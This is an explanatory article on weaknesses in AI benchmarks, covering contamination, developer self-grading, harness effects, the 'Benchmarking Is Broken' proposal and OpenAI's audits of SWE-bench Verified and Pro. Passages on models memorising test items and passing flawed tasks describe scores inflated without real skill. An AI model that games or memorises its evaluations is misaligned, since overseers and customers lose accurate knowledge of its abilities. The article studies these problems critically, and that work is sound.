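# Criticism of AI benchmarking: faulty tests, developers who grade themselves, and proposals for independent judges

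## What a benchmark is and who builds, runs and grades it

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same set to many models, now mostly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and compare the scores. The practice dates from the late 1950s and has changed the field's direction more than once. According to John Pavlus's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), poor results on a 1987 speech-to-text test contributed to a 25-year shortage of AI funding, and the image-labelling contest ImageNet revived interest in 2012.

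Benchmark scores now affect decisions well outside research. A firm choosing a coding assistant will come across leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by benchmark score. Vats and Golev (2026) note in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that these typically list a model's name and the share of tasks it solved, with little about the software around the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that leaderboards also direct research investment towards models by crediting them with gains that often come from that software. The EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", according to Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

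Much of the criticism of benchmarks comes from the worry that the people who gain from a good score often help to produce it.

### A small test, from question to score

Some railway enthusiasts want to know if language models can plan a train journey. They write forty questions and name the set Timetable-40. Each question, or item, contains a page of a timetable and a problem, such as finding the latest train a traveller can catch from Ashby to reach Corley by 11:00. The writers store the correct answer with each item, and for this one it is 09:42. Twenty-four items involve direct trains and sixteen involve a change.

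A model can take the test only through software that presents each item, specifies the form of the answer, limits time and attempts, and perhaps supplies a calculator. This software and its settings are called the harness (many papers say "scaffold"). The answer then goes to the grader, which decides whether it counts as correct. Here the grader is a ten-line program that compares the model's last line with the stored answer. Other benchmarks use a person or another AI model.

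A company, known in the field as the developer, enters its model, Heron. Heron gets 28 items right every time, 6 wrong every time, and the remaining 6 right about half the time, so it averages 31 out of 40. It goes onto the leaderboard at 77.5%, just below a rival's model at 80%.

That gap means very little, because another set of forty questions of the same kind could easily have put Heron ahead. The usual standard error of a score *s* on *n* items is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which for Heron is 6.6 percentage points. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

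### Five jobs, and what a developer can change in each

Producing a benchmark result involves writing the items, paying for the work, running the test, grading the answers and choosing what to publish. One company can do all five jobs. Suppose Heron's developer does, and that nobody there ever lies.

Whoever writes the items decides what counts as planning a journey. The developer's staff will naturally try their drafts on Heron and check the items it fails most closely, because a failure may mean the question is faulty. Suppose they replace four items about awkward connections, which Heron always gets wrong, with four about direct trains, which it always gets right. Each new item is fair, but Heron's average rises from 31 to 35 out of 40, or 87.5%.

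A funder can influence a benchmark indirectly, without changing any of its questions, by choosing its subject, asking for an early copy to check the file format, or keeping a say over the release date. An early copy helps a developer that funds the test even if nobody trains on it, because the developer learns what kind of questions to expect.

The developer could also change how the test is run. Using the original forty items again, it could allow Heron three attempts at each and count an item as solved if any attempt succeeds. Heron would then solve the six doubtful items seven times in eight, and its average would rise to 83%. The developer could disclose all of this in a footnote.

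A model's score depends partly on the harness used to run it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 scores 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, while the same model scores 77.6% with the best open-source harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, attributes gaps of this size to prompt design, selection among candidate answers and extra computing, rather than to any difference in the model's ability. Zhang and colleagues report a wider gap on the related SWE-bench Pro, where Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another with the standardised harness.

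Vats and Golev found a smaller effect when they swapped harnesses around a fixed model. The pass rate changed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. The number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) used per solved task varied much more, by up to fortyfold. How much the harness matters probably depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.85 on a test of reproducing published research to 0.15 on a test of web browsing, with wide margins of error on both.

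Grading can also change the result. Two of Heron's six sure failures are right answers in the wrong format, such as "the 9.42 from platform 3" where the answer key has 09:42. A grader that accepts them is arguably better, and it raises Heron's score to 82.5%. But if nobody rechecks the rival's failures just as leniently, Heron overtakes it only because the two were graded by different standards.

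Finally, the developer chooses what to publish. It can run the test five times and report the best score, which will be about 81% on average. It can also report only the direct trains, where Heron scores 22 out of 24, or 92%. Reruns of real tests can differ by more than Heron's do. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one model took the same 15 customer-service tasks twice under identical settings and scored 73%, then 87%. A developer who published only the second score would still have obtained it honestly.

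Together, the new items, the extra attempts and the lenient grader would bring Heron's average to 98% without any change to the model.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) pooled 101,955 published results and found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had a score from only one party, which was not always the developer. Developers were the sole source for 15.1% of pairings on benchmarks of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Of 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measurement, 94 diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of this disagreement may be chance, because the threshold makes no allowance for sampling noise. It is also hard for outsiders to find the cause. Where developers and outside testers had both published a score, the developers'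 reports contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outside testers' reports contained 17% of them.

An outside tester can have interests of its own. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) sorts 248 evaluations published after a model's release into 211 by third parties, 17 by developers, and 20 in which a developer tested competitors' models alongside its own. The study labels the competitors' results "third-party", which is accurate, but the developer running the tests has a stake in how its rivals score. To count as independent, an evaluator must also have nothing to gain from the result and not need the developer's permission to publish.

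### How scores go wrong

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test items or their answers. If someone posts Timetable-40 with its answers on a rail forum, and next year's models train on a copy of the web that includes the forum, a model can produce 09:42 without using the timetable. Eriksson and colleagues cite a well-known early case from 2023, in which GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems added to the programming site Codeforces before 5 September 2021 but none added later.

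The obvious defence is a held-out set, which is a group of questions that the test's owners keep secret so that developers can't train or tune a model on them. The enthusiasts might publish twenty questions and keep the other twenty secret. Statisticians always recommended something like this, but machine-learning researchers mostly ignored them and put their test sets online, as Moritz Hardt recounts in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems). Held-out questions can still leak, because many leading models run only on their developers' servers and a tester must send the questions there to get answers. Sebastian Ruder warns about this in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* (NLP News).

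Selective reporting means publishing favourable results and leaving out the others. Heron's 92% on direct trains would be an example if the announcement omitted the result for connections.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near the top that it no longer separates them, as when five models all get 39 or 40 on Timetable-40. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested 60 text benchmarks for saturation. They divided the gap between the first and fifth model by the standard error of that gap, and on the resulting index they rated 29 of the 60 as highly or very highly saturated. That count depends on how the formula handles test size. It treats a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. When they used the full number of items, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, although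 the order of the benchmarks changed little. The index also counts close scores at any level as saturation, so a benchmark can rate as saturated while every leading model still does badly on it. Held-out sets showed no clear sign of preventing saturation, but the sample had only four of them. Saturation can also be good news, because near-perfect scores on a sound test may simply mean that models have learned the skill it measures.

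A test's soundness depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Timetable-40 would have low construct validity as a test of "travel planning" because no item involves a fare or a missed connection. Bean and colleagues describe the problem as a chain from an ability to a task to a scoring rule. In the benchmark GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is school word problems, and the rule is an exact match with the stored answer. A link in the chain can fail without anyone noticing. For example, AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's success on it would therefore not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Only 53% of the papers in the review offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant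 to.

Goodhart's law describes what happens once people start working towards the score. The economist Charles Goodhart first made the observation about British monetary policy in 1975, and *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper on audits of universities, gave it the familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Heron's developer might pay contractors to write 50,000 timetable exercises and train Heron on them. None of the exercises comes from Timetable-40, so there is no contamination. Heron's score rises to 95%, but it is still very bad at telling a stranded traveller to take the bus. Secrecy alone is a weak remedy because a held-out set stops a model from memorising the answers, but the developer can still drill it on the format without breaking any rule.

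### Two meanings of "its own judge"

In *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues urged the field not to let AI "be its own judge". The phrase can mean that developers assess their own models, or that AI models grade answers from AI models.

It is reasonable for developers to test their own models, and they could hardly build them otherwise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes between two uses of a benchmark. During development it serves as a compass, and a rough score is good enough if it points in the right direction. At the end it serves as a certificate, evidence for other people that the product works, and they need to be able to trust the level of the score. Problems arise when a developer presents a score meant to guide development as evidence for customers, because the developer may have done all five jobs in the process that produced it.

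Some benchmarks use an LLM judge, a large language model that marks other models' answers. Benchmark builders use one because a short program can check a train time but cannot judge an essay or a piece of medical advice, and human graders are slow and expensive. In Bean and colleagues' review, which covers papers up to 2024, 17% of benchmarks used an LLM judge for at least part of the scoring and 3% relied on one entirely.

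Either practice can occur without the other. A developer that runs Timetable-40 in-house with the original answer key is assessing its own model, but no AI does the grading. If a university group with no stake in any company has an LLM judge mark a thousand essays by other models, any conflict of interest would come from the judge's preferences. Heron's developer would combine the two practices if it replaced the ten-line program with Heron and had it mark its own answers.

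## The 2025 paper "Benchmarking Is Broken"

Wohnig and colleagues released their paper in October 2025 and published it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as a position paper. It argues a case and reports no experiments of its own. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Benchmark scores steer investment, research and public trust, so errors in them do real damage.
2. Developers and benchmark builders have many ways to distort a score, and current norms allow most of them.
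3. Appeals to good behaviour won't fix this, because everyone in the competition gains by bending the rules a little.
4. Human exams such as the SAT and GRE, used for admission to American universities, have had decades to deal with the same temptations. They rely on supervision, regular updates and strict procedures.
5. AI therefore needs a similar exam, with secret questions and shared rules, alongside the open benchmarks that researchers already use.

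Most people who work on benchmarks would accept that scores matter and that developers can distort them. The extent of contamination is more open to doubt, and so is whether an exam designed for people would work on software whose owner can read every question.

### The charges

Wohnig and colleagues put contamination first, and regard it as increasingly inevitable now that developers train models on trillions of tokens. A developer could also put a test into the training data on purpose, as some people alleged Meta did with Llama 4.

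"Benchmarking Is Broken" also warns that a benchmark's builders could collude with a developer to make a test that suits one model, though it names no case of this. Biased test data can have the same effect by accident. If models A and B each solve 50 of 100 tasks, and A solves 25 that B fails, a test made only of those 25 gives A 100% and B zero, although the two are equally good. According to the paper, there is a similar bias in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions whose builders kept only those that five chosen models had failed. The paper also lists selective reporting, which even a fair test doesn't prevent.

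Other complaints concern neglect more than cheating. Machine-learning researchers get more credit for a new model than for a careful dataset, so they recycle old test sets and document them badly. Websites that share benchmarks often leave out the licence or any account of how people labelled the data. Each benchmark also tends to have its own scoring rule and scripts, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare.

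Private benchmarks leak less, but Wohnig and colleagues don't consider them a solution. The owner alone decides who may take the test, when the questions change and how to score the answers. Outsiders can't tell whether a model improved or the owner chose favourable questions. This criticism is awkward for Wohnig and colleagues because their own exam also depends on secret questions, but they would make the secrecy temporary and share control among many institutions.

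The last criticism in "Benchmarking Is Broken" is that nobody supervises the tests. AI evaluations have no identity checks or appeals process, and a team can often submit as many times as it likes or even fine-tune its model (train it further) on the test set. The paper adds that this penalises careful researchers, who report lower scores than less scrupulous rivals.

### Where the 45% and the 57% come from

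Contamination is the only charge the paper backs with measured rates. Wohnig and colleagues write that audits report "over 45% overlap" on question-answering benchmarks, and that GPT-4 "infers masked MMLU answers in 57% of cases". MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They cite *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) for both figures.

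The 57% figure is in that study, but "masked answers" is misleading because the hidden text was a wrong option, not the correct answer. Deng and colleagues gave the model a question, the correct answer and all but one of the wrong options, and asked it to write the missing option word for word. Subject knowledge is enough to work out the right answer, but it offers no obvious way to predict which wrong answers the examiner wrote. To make guessing harder, the researchers first removed questions with yes-or-no options, mathematical symbols or options that closely resembled each other. GPT-4 produced the exact missing text for 57% of the remaining questions, and ChatGPT for 52%.

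This is good evidence that the models had seen at least some of MMLU, but weaker evidence that they had seen 57% of it. One successful guess was on a question about which option was not a non-state actor threatening the United States. The correct answer was China, and ChatGPT filled in the missing option with "Drug traffickers", exactly as in the test. A well-read person who had never seen the question might have written the same. When Deng and colleagues deliberately trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, its success rate rose to nearly 100%. So memorisation produces high rates, but the experiment can't show how high the rate would be for an equally capable model that had never seen the test.

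The figure is also specific to certain models and one benchmark. GPT-4, which dates from 2023, guessed the missing option between 0% and 12% of the time on the five other benchmarks in the same experiment. Two small open models, Llama 2-13B and Mistral-7B, got 0% and 1% on MMLU, although this may partly reflect trouble with the instructions. Deng and colleagues report that most of the other open models they tried tended to give the correct answer whatever the prompt asked for.

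The 45% is harder to trace. Deng and colleagues searched two public training corpora, The Pile and C4, for text resembling seven benchmarks, but reported similarity scores, not the share of questions that overlapped. The nearest number is 45.17, which is a search-engine relevance score for the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, not a percentage. Volunteers who checked a sample of 100 items by hand judged 23 to be contaminated.

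The figure of "over 45% overlap on QA benchmarks" more likely comes from *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023), which the position paper does not cite. Li and colleagues searched the web for the questions of six benchmarks and checked whether the pages they found were in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. They found 45.8% of the questions from C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, which was the highest share of the six. The share was 29.1% for MMLU, 12.4% for HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and 1.1% for Winogrande, whose questions were written from scratch. If this is the source, the position paper presents the highest of six results as a general finding. The results also show only what a model trained on Common Crawl could have read, and a particular model may not have read all of it.

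### What newer studies find

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a far lower estimate of GPT-4's contamination with MMLU questions, about 0.6%, based on comparing 1,000 random questions with the model's pre-training data. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI counted only matching strings of at least 50 characters and left out later stages of training. The 0.6% and the 57% can both be accurate because OpenAI measured copied text, while the 57% is a rate of successful guesses.

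*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) later repeated the guessing test on six newer models. The test flagged an average of 72.5% of 513 MMLU questions across the models, but a search for matching text found contamination in only 13.8% of the same questions. The higher figure appears to include partial matches. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, partly reconstructed 76.6% of the options and reproduced none exactly, which could indicate partial memorization or just good guessing.

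Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring how well models can do by guessing alone. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, they gave the test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using three existing benchmarks and questions they had just created. The models did much better on the existing benchmarks, which fits with contamination. But they also guessed some options in the new questions, which no model could have memorised, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the item. The models may have guessed these options partly because Gemini had written the new questions and Claude had checked them.

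*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a stricter test on four open base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models recited other questions from the same benchmark. An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any answer options and the stored answer. By this standard, 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, counted as leaked for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which also reproduced a typing error from one of the problems. The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base was 9%.

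These studies give very different figures for MMLU alone:

| Study | What it counted | Result for MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Sampled questions with text matching GPT-4's pre-training data | about 0.6% |
| *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* | Questions that a base model recited in full with the answer | under 0.1% to 6.9%, depending on the model |
| *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* | Sampled questions flagged by a search for matching text | 13.8% |
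| Li and colleagues | Questions found on pages in Common Crawl | 29.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | Hidden wrong options that GPT-4 reproduced exactly, after filtering | 57% |
| *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* | Sampled questions flagged by the guessing test, average of six models | 72.5% |

The shares in the table don't show how much contamination raises scores, which is what leaderboard readers mostly want to know. Li and colleagues compared models' accuracy on contaminated and clean questions and found gains of up to 14% on C-Eval and 7% on HellaSwag, but very little on MMLU, even though more than a quarter of its questions were online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* puts the gain on MMLU at 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the subject area. When its authors reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly, accuracy fell by 7 points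 on average and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the new wording was harder to follow.

The effect on rankings can be larger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place among the four models to last, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to below 4%, which can't be a serious estimate of its programming ability. But the method also misses anything a model memorised and didn't recite. Despite the paper's title, four base models from a single year can't show that leaks are accelerating.

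The position paper is right that contamination is common and can mislead, but its two headline figures make the problem look more uniform than it is. Contamination varies enormously from one benchmark or developer to another, and some developers keep most of it out.

### How far the comparison with human exams goes

Many of the rules that make exams fair would also work for AI benchmarks. An exam board can keep its questions secret until exam day, give every candidate the same conditions, limit the number of attempts and have someone other than the candidate mark the answers. In the railway benchmark example, these rules would have stopped Heron's developer from replacing awkward questions, allowing three attempts or publishing the best of five runs.

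The comparison with a student's exam fails because a developer can keep and reuse the questions. A student vaguely remembers a few of them, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can log them, pay experts to answer them and train its next model on the results before that model takes the same test. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that a question may reach the training data through an earlier test of another model from the same developer, and that the new model's first score may therefore be too high.

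Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, grades answers with rules that the model doesn't see while it works. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used an AI judge to look for models stating these rules without having been told them. The judge found this on 1 of 63 tasks for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and on 9 of 63 for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. On one task, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden rules required for a four-part chorale. Harmony textbooks also give standard ranges, so that case alone proves little, but the difference between the versions is harder to dismiss. It isn't clear how the rules reached the model. The developer didn't necessarily log them during a test, since they may have been available elsewhere.

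A model's identity is also harder to check than that of a human candidate, who can show an invigilator a passport. An examiner who sends questions over the internet can't easily tell whether the answers come from the model on sale or from a version tuned for the exam. "Benchmarking Is Broken" proposes running every model in a sealed environment that the examiners control. That would also deal with logging, but developers would have to let their most valuable software leave their servers, at least in some protected form.

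Exams written for people can also end up in a model's training data. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the GRE's two writing tasks, and according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* both were already in its training data. So were 53% of the multiple-choice questions in an American school exam on English language. GPT-4 scored 58% on those questions and 48% on the rest.

Supervision doesn't improve a test's construct validity, either. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably do much that the exam doesn't test, but nobody can assume this of a language model with the same score.

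### Two conditions for the fairest score

Wohnig and colleagues set two conditions for the fairest possible score. The examiners must write the questions before a model is released and keep them secret until the test. They must also test all eligible models at the same time on the same questions and never use those questions for scoring again.

Each condition prevents a particular kind of unfairness. If the railway enthusiasts wrote new questions after trying Heron, they could choose ones that Heron was likely to fail, perhaps without meaning to, so they write the questions first. If they tested Heron in March and used the same questions on Heron 2 in September, its developer would have had six months to train on them, so they test all the models together and then discard the questions.

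"Benchmarking Is Broken" calls this ideal "extremely demanding" because somebody must keep writing good questions that will be used only once. A developer that finishes a model just after a round must also wait for the next one. The paper's proposed platform, PeerBench, prioritizes instant scores for new models, so its prototype doesn't meet the second condition.

Comparisons over time also become less reliable. If Heron and its rival had taken different sets of forty questions, one in spring and one in autumn, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(6.6² + 6.3²), or about 9 points, even if both sets were equally hard. An easier autumn set would make the comparison even less reliable. "Benchmarking Is Broken" suggests adjusting scores between rounds, but an AI exam might have only thirty candidates from which to estimate how hard each set was, compared with thousands for a human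 exam.

AI could make the questions much cheaper. Islam and colleagues used it to produce 1,854 questions from textbooks for $515, or about 28 cents each. Experts found errors in 3 of 100 randomly chosen machine-learning questions and in none of the 102 on finance. But the experts needed about 24 minutes per question, so checking the whole set would take about 740 hours. Secrecy is also a problem, because if a company's model writes or checks the questions, the company's systems have handled them before the exam begins, which the first condition is supposed to prevent.

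### Objections and replies

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper. Its authors do raise four objections themselves.

One objection is that open benchmarks have helped AI to progress quickly, because anyone can use them to find out why a model fails. Wohnig and colleagues reply that old and retired questions would stay public for practice, and only the certified score would depend on secret ones. This is a good answer, and not a very radical one, since *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that benchmarks commonly have a public set for developers' experiments and a private set with restricted access. Wohnig and colleagues' proposal differs mainly in who would control the private set.

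Secret questions might favour certain methods without anyone noticing. To guard against this, *Benchmarking Is Broken* proposes a board with rotating members from several institutions, and published statistics on the topics and difficulty of each exam. It also proposes releasing every question once it is retired, so that outsiders could eventually find a biased exam, though perhaps only after its scores had been used in advertisements and investment decisions. The questions may not stay secret, either. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even benchmarks with restricted access can enter training data indirectly, for instance when a developer trains one model on the output of another.

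A slower exam might also discourage the experiments people run when a leaderboard gives immediate scores. "Benchmarking Is Broken" accepts the delay in exchange for reliable results. Researchers could still experiment on public data, and the paper expects uncertainty about the exam to push them towards more general methods, though it offers no evidence for this. The effect is plausible if the exam changes a lot from round to round, but if only the questions change, developers can still train for the format.

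The remaining objection is cost. According to Eriksson and colleagues, developers like benchmarks partly because they are cheap and quick enough to run repeatedly during development. An exam needs secure questions, a dedicated server and enough computing power to run every model. Wohnig and colleagues propose modest entry fees and public funding to help academics take part, but give no budget. They suggest a neutral host, such as the US standards agency NIST, the industry consortium MLCommons or a new non-profit foundation.

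### The link with Forest AI

Two of the paper's authors, Ruben Wolff and Mikołaj Glinka, give their affiliation as Forest AI, a company that sells tools and data for testing AI. The company's home page, *AI Validation Infrastructure*, lists Wolff as chief executive, Glinka as chief technology officer, and PeerBench as one of the company's products. The conference version of the paper includes Wolff as an author but not Glinka.

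The paper lists the company only as an affiliation and doesn't explain its connection with the platform. The authors present PeerBench as a non-profit community project, and Forest AI labels it open source, so the company may not earn anything from it directly. But it also sells private test data and a validation service for businesses, which are easier to sell if customers believe existing benchmarks are broken. Its home page advertises a "NeurIPS'25 validated methodology", which is an exaggeration, since NeurIPS accepted a position paper that included no trial of the platform.

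None of this makes the argument wrong, and most of the authors work at universities or research institutes. Selling tests also gives Forest AI no obvious reason to prefer one developer's model to another's. That could change with the marketplace for "validated AI solutions" that its home page describes as coming soon.

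## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

"Benchmarking Is Broken" mostly describes problems that a benchmark could have. In 2026 OpenAI published two audits that document actual problems in a well-known pair, SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Both test whether a model can repair real software, and for nearly two years developers used them as leading evidence that a model could program. OpenAI helped build Verified and advertised its models with scores on both benchmarks, but eventually withdrew its support for both.

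### How a task works

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss its faults. Someone reports a bug, and another programmer writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The programmer usually adds tests, which are short programs that check whether the code now behaves as it should. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, then review the patch and merge it.

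SWE-bench, which researchers released in 2023, turns such episodes from 12 open-source Python projects into exam questions:

1. The model receives the bug report and the project's code as it stood before the repair.
2. It edits the code without seeing the original patch or the tests.
3. The grader runs tests that failed before the original patch and passed after it, to check the repair. It also runs tests that passed both before and after, to check that the model hasn't broken anything else.
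4. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

Grading takes few resources and no human judgment, but developers did not write the tests for this purpose. They knew the original patch, so a test can easily depend on one of its details. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where the code ignored one of its settings. To pass, a model must make the program issue a warning that the bug report does not ask for, in the exact words that the maintainers settled on in a later discussion.

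OpenAI set out to remove tasks like this. It had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three to a task, and discarded the 68.3% in which any of the three found a serious fault. Working with SWE-bench's creators, OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set. Some of that rise may reflect an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks that the developers had rated as equally hard. OpenAI published the developers' labels for every task they screened.

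OpenAI also had a safety reason for the work. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, used SWE-bench to help judge how far a model could act on its own. A test that rejects good answers makes a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. In 2024, OpenAI warned that the internet text used to train models had probably included the tasks.

### The audit of Verified

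By February 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

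They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types of data a program uses. The tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails before the tests check what its code does.

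In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. For example, a patch to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs, and the task described only one, but the tests covered all three. The other seven tasks had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass any of them fairly, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, only about 14 tasks above the best published score of 80.9%. Verified would then have been almost saturated, even though the leading model still seemed to fail about one task in five.

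That reading assumes that models can't pass the flawed tasks, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. If the top-scoring model also passed 31 of the 82 flawed tasks, it would have solved about 373 of the other 418, or 89%, leaving about 45 genuine failures.

The audit was also much better at finding tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient. Models tend to pass tests that accept bad patches, and the sample excluded tasks that o3 always passed.

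### Fixes from memory

A model can pass an unfair test if it remembers details that the task description leaves unclear. One task from the web framework Django requires a new setting named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on the task includes a note that this setting may have been added around Django 4.1, which the model had apparently learned from the project's release notes.

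OpenAI then tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for memorisation. It had GPT-5 question each model about every task in Verified, changing its approach over as many as 15 turns. Another model judged how much each answer revealed, and staff checked the published examples by hand. GPT-5.2 reproduced the key lines of one fix from a fragment of the bug report. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini gave a task's description and fix from its identification number alone.

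The Gemini example is the most convincing, because the number contains no clue to the bug beyond the name of the project. In the other cases GPT-5 had the answer and might have revealed part of it, although a judge model screened for that. OpenAI's examples show that all three models had memorised some of the test. Because OpenAI published no count for each model, they don't show how much, or whether one company's model had memorised more than another's. OpenAI also says that models do better on tasks they have seen, but gives no figures.

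OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Until better tests arrived, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

### The audit of Pro

SWE-Bench Pro comes from Scale AI, a data company in which Meta holds a large stake. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had used the benchmark in advertising before recommending it to others. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025) reports OpenAI's announcement that its new model had beaten all others with a score of 56.4%.

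OpenAI based the recommendation mainly on contamination. Its questioning method had found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. But Pro, like Verified, takes its tasks from the history of existing projects, so its tests were likely to have the same problems. In its February post, OpenAI doesn't mention checking for them.

OpenAI made that check in July, after the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In this process, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed every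 flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one faulty task, from the OpenLibrary project. The instructions specified a single space in some text, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as closely. It could also be lower if the engineers expected to find faults in tasks they knew had been flagged. OpenAI asked them to form a view before reading the filter's analysis, but it doesn't mention including sound tasks to check how often the engineers would wrongly call them faulty.

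### A top score above the ceiling

The maximum score for Pro can be calculated the same way as for Verified, after leaving tasks with overly lenient tests out of the count of broken tasks. Those tasks don't lower the maximum because even an incomplete patch can pass. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers put 9.4% there.

| | Verified | Pro, agent review | Pro, engineers |
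|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Judged flawed or broken | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Mainly too lenient | no such category | 30 | 69 |
| Others, which a correct patch might fail | 82 | 170 | 180 |
| Ceiling if none of these can be passed | 83.6% | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3% | 80.3% |

The best score on Pro was roughly four or five percentage points above the ceiling. Even if the model that achieved it solved every fair task, it must also have passed at least 26 of the tasks judged unfair in the agent review, or 36 of those the engineers judged unfair. If it solved nine in ten of the fair tasks, it must have passed about half of the unfair ones.

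This suggests, but doesn't prove, that something other than programming skill raised the score. A model can sometimes pass a strict test without having seen the patch. For example, if a project names all its functions in a certain style, a model that studies the code may choose the expected name. The auditors may also have called some tasks broken that were only vague.

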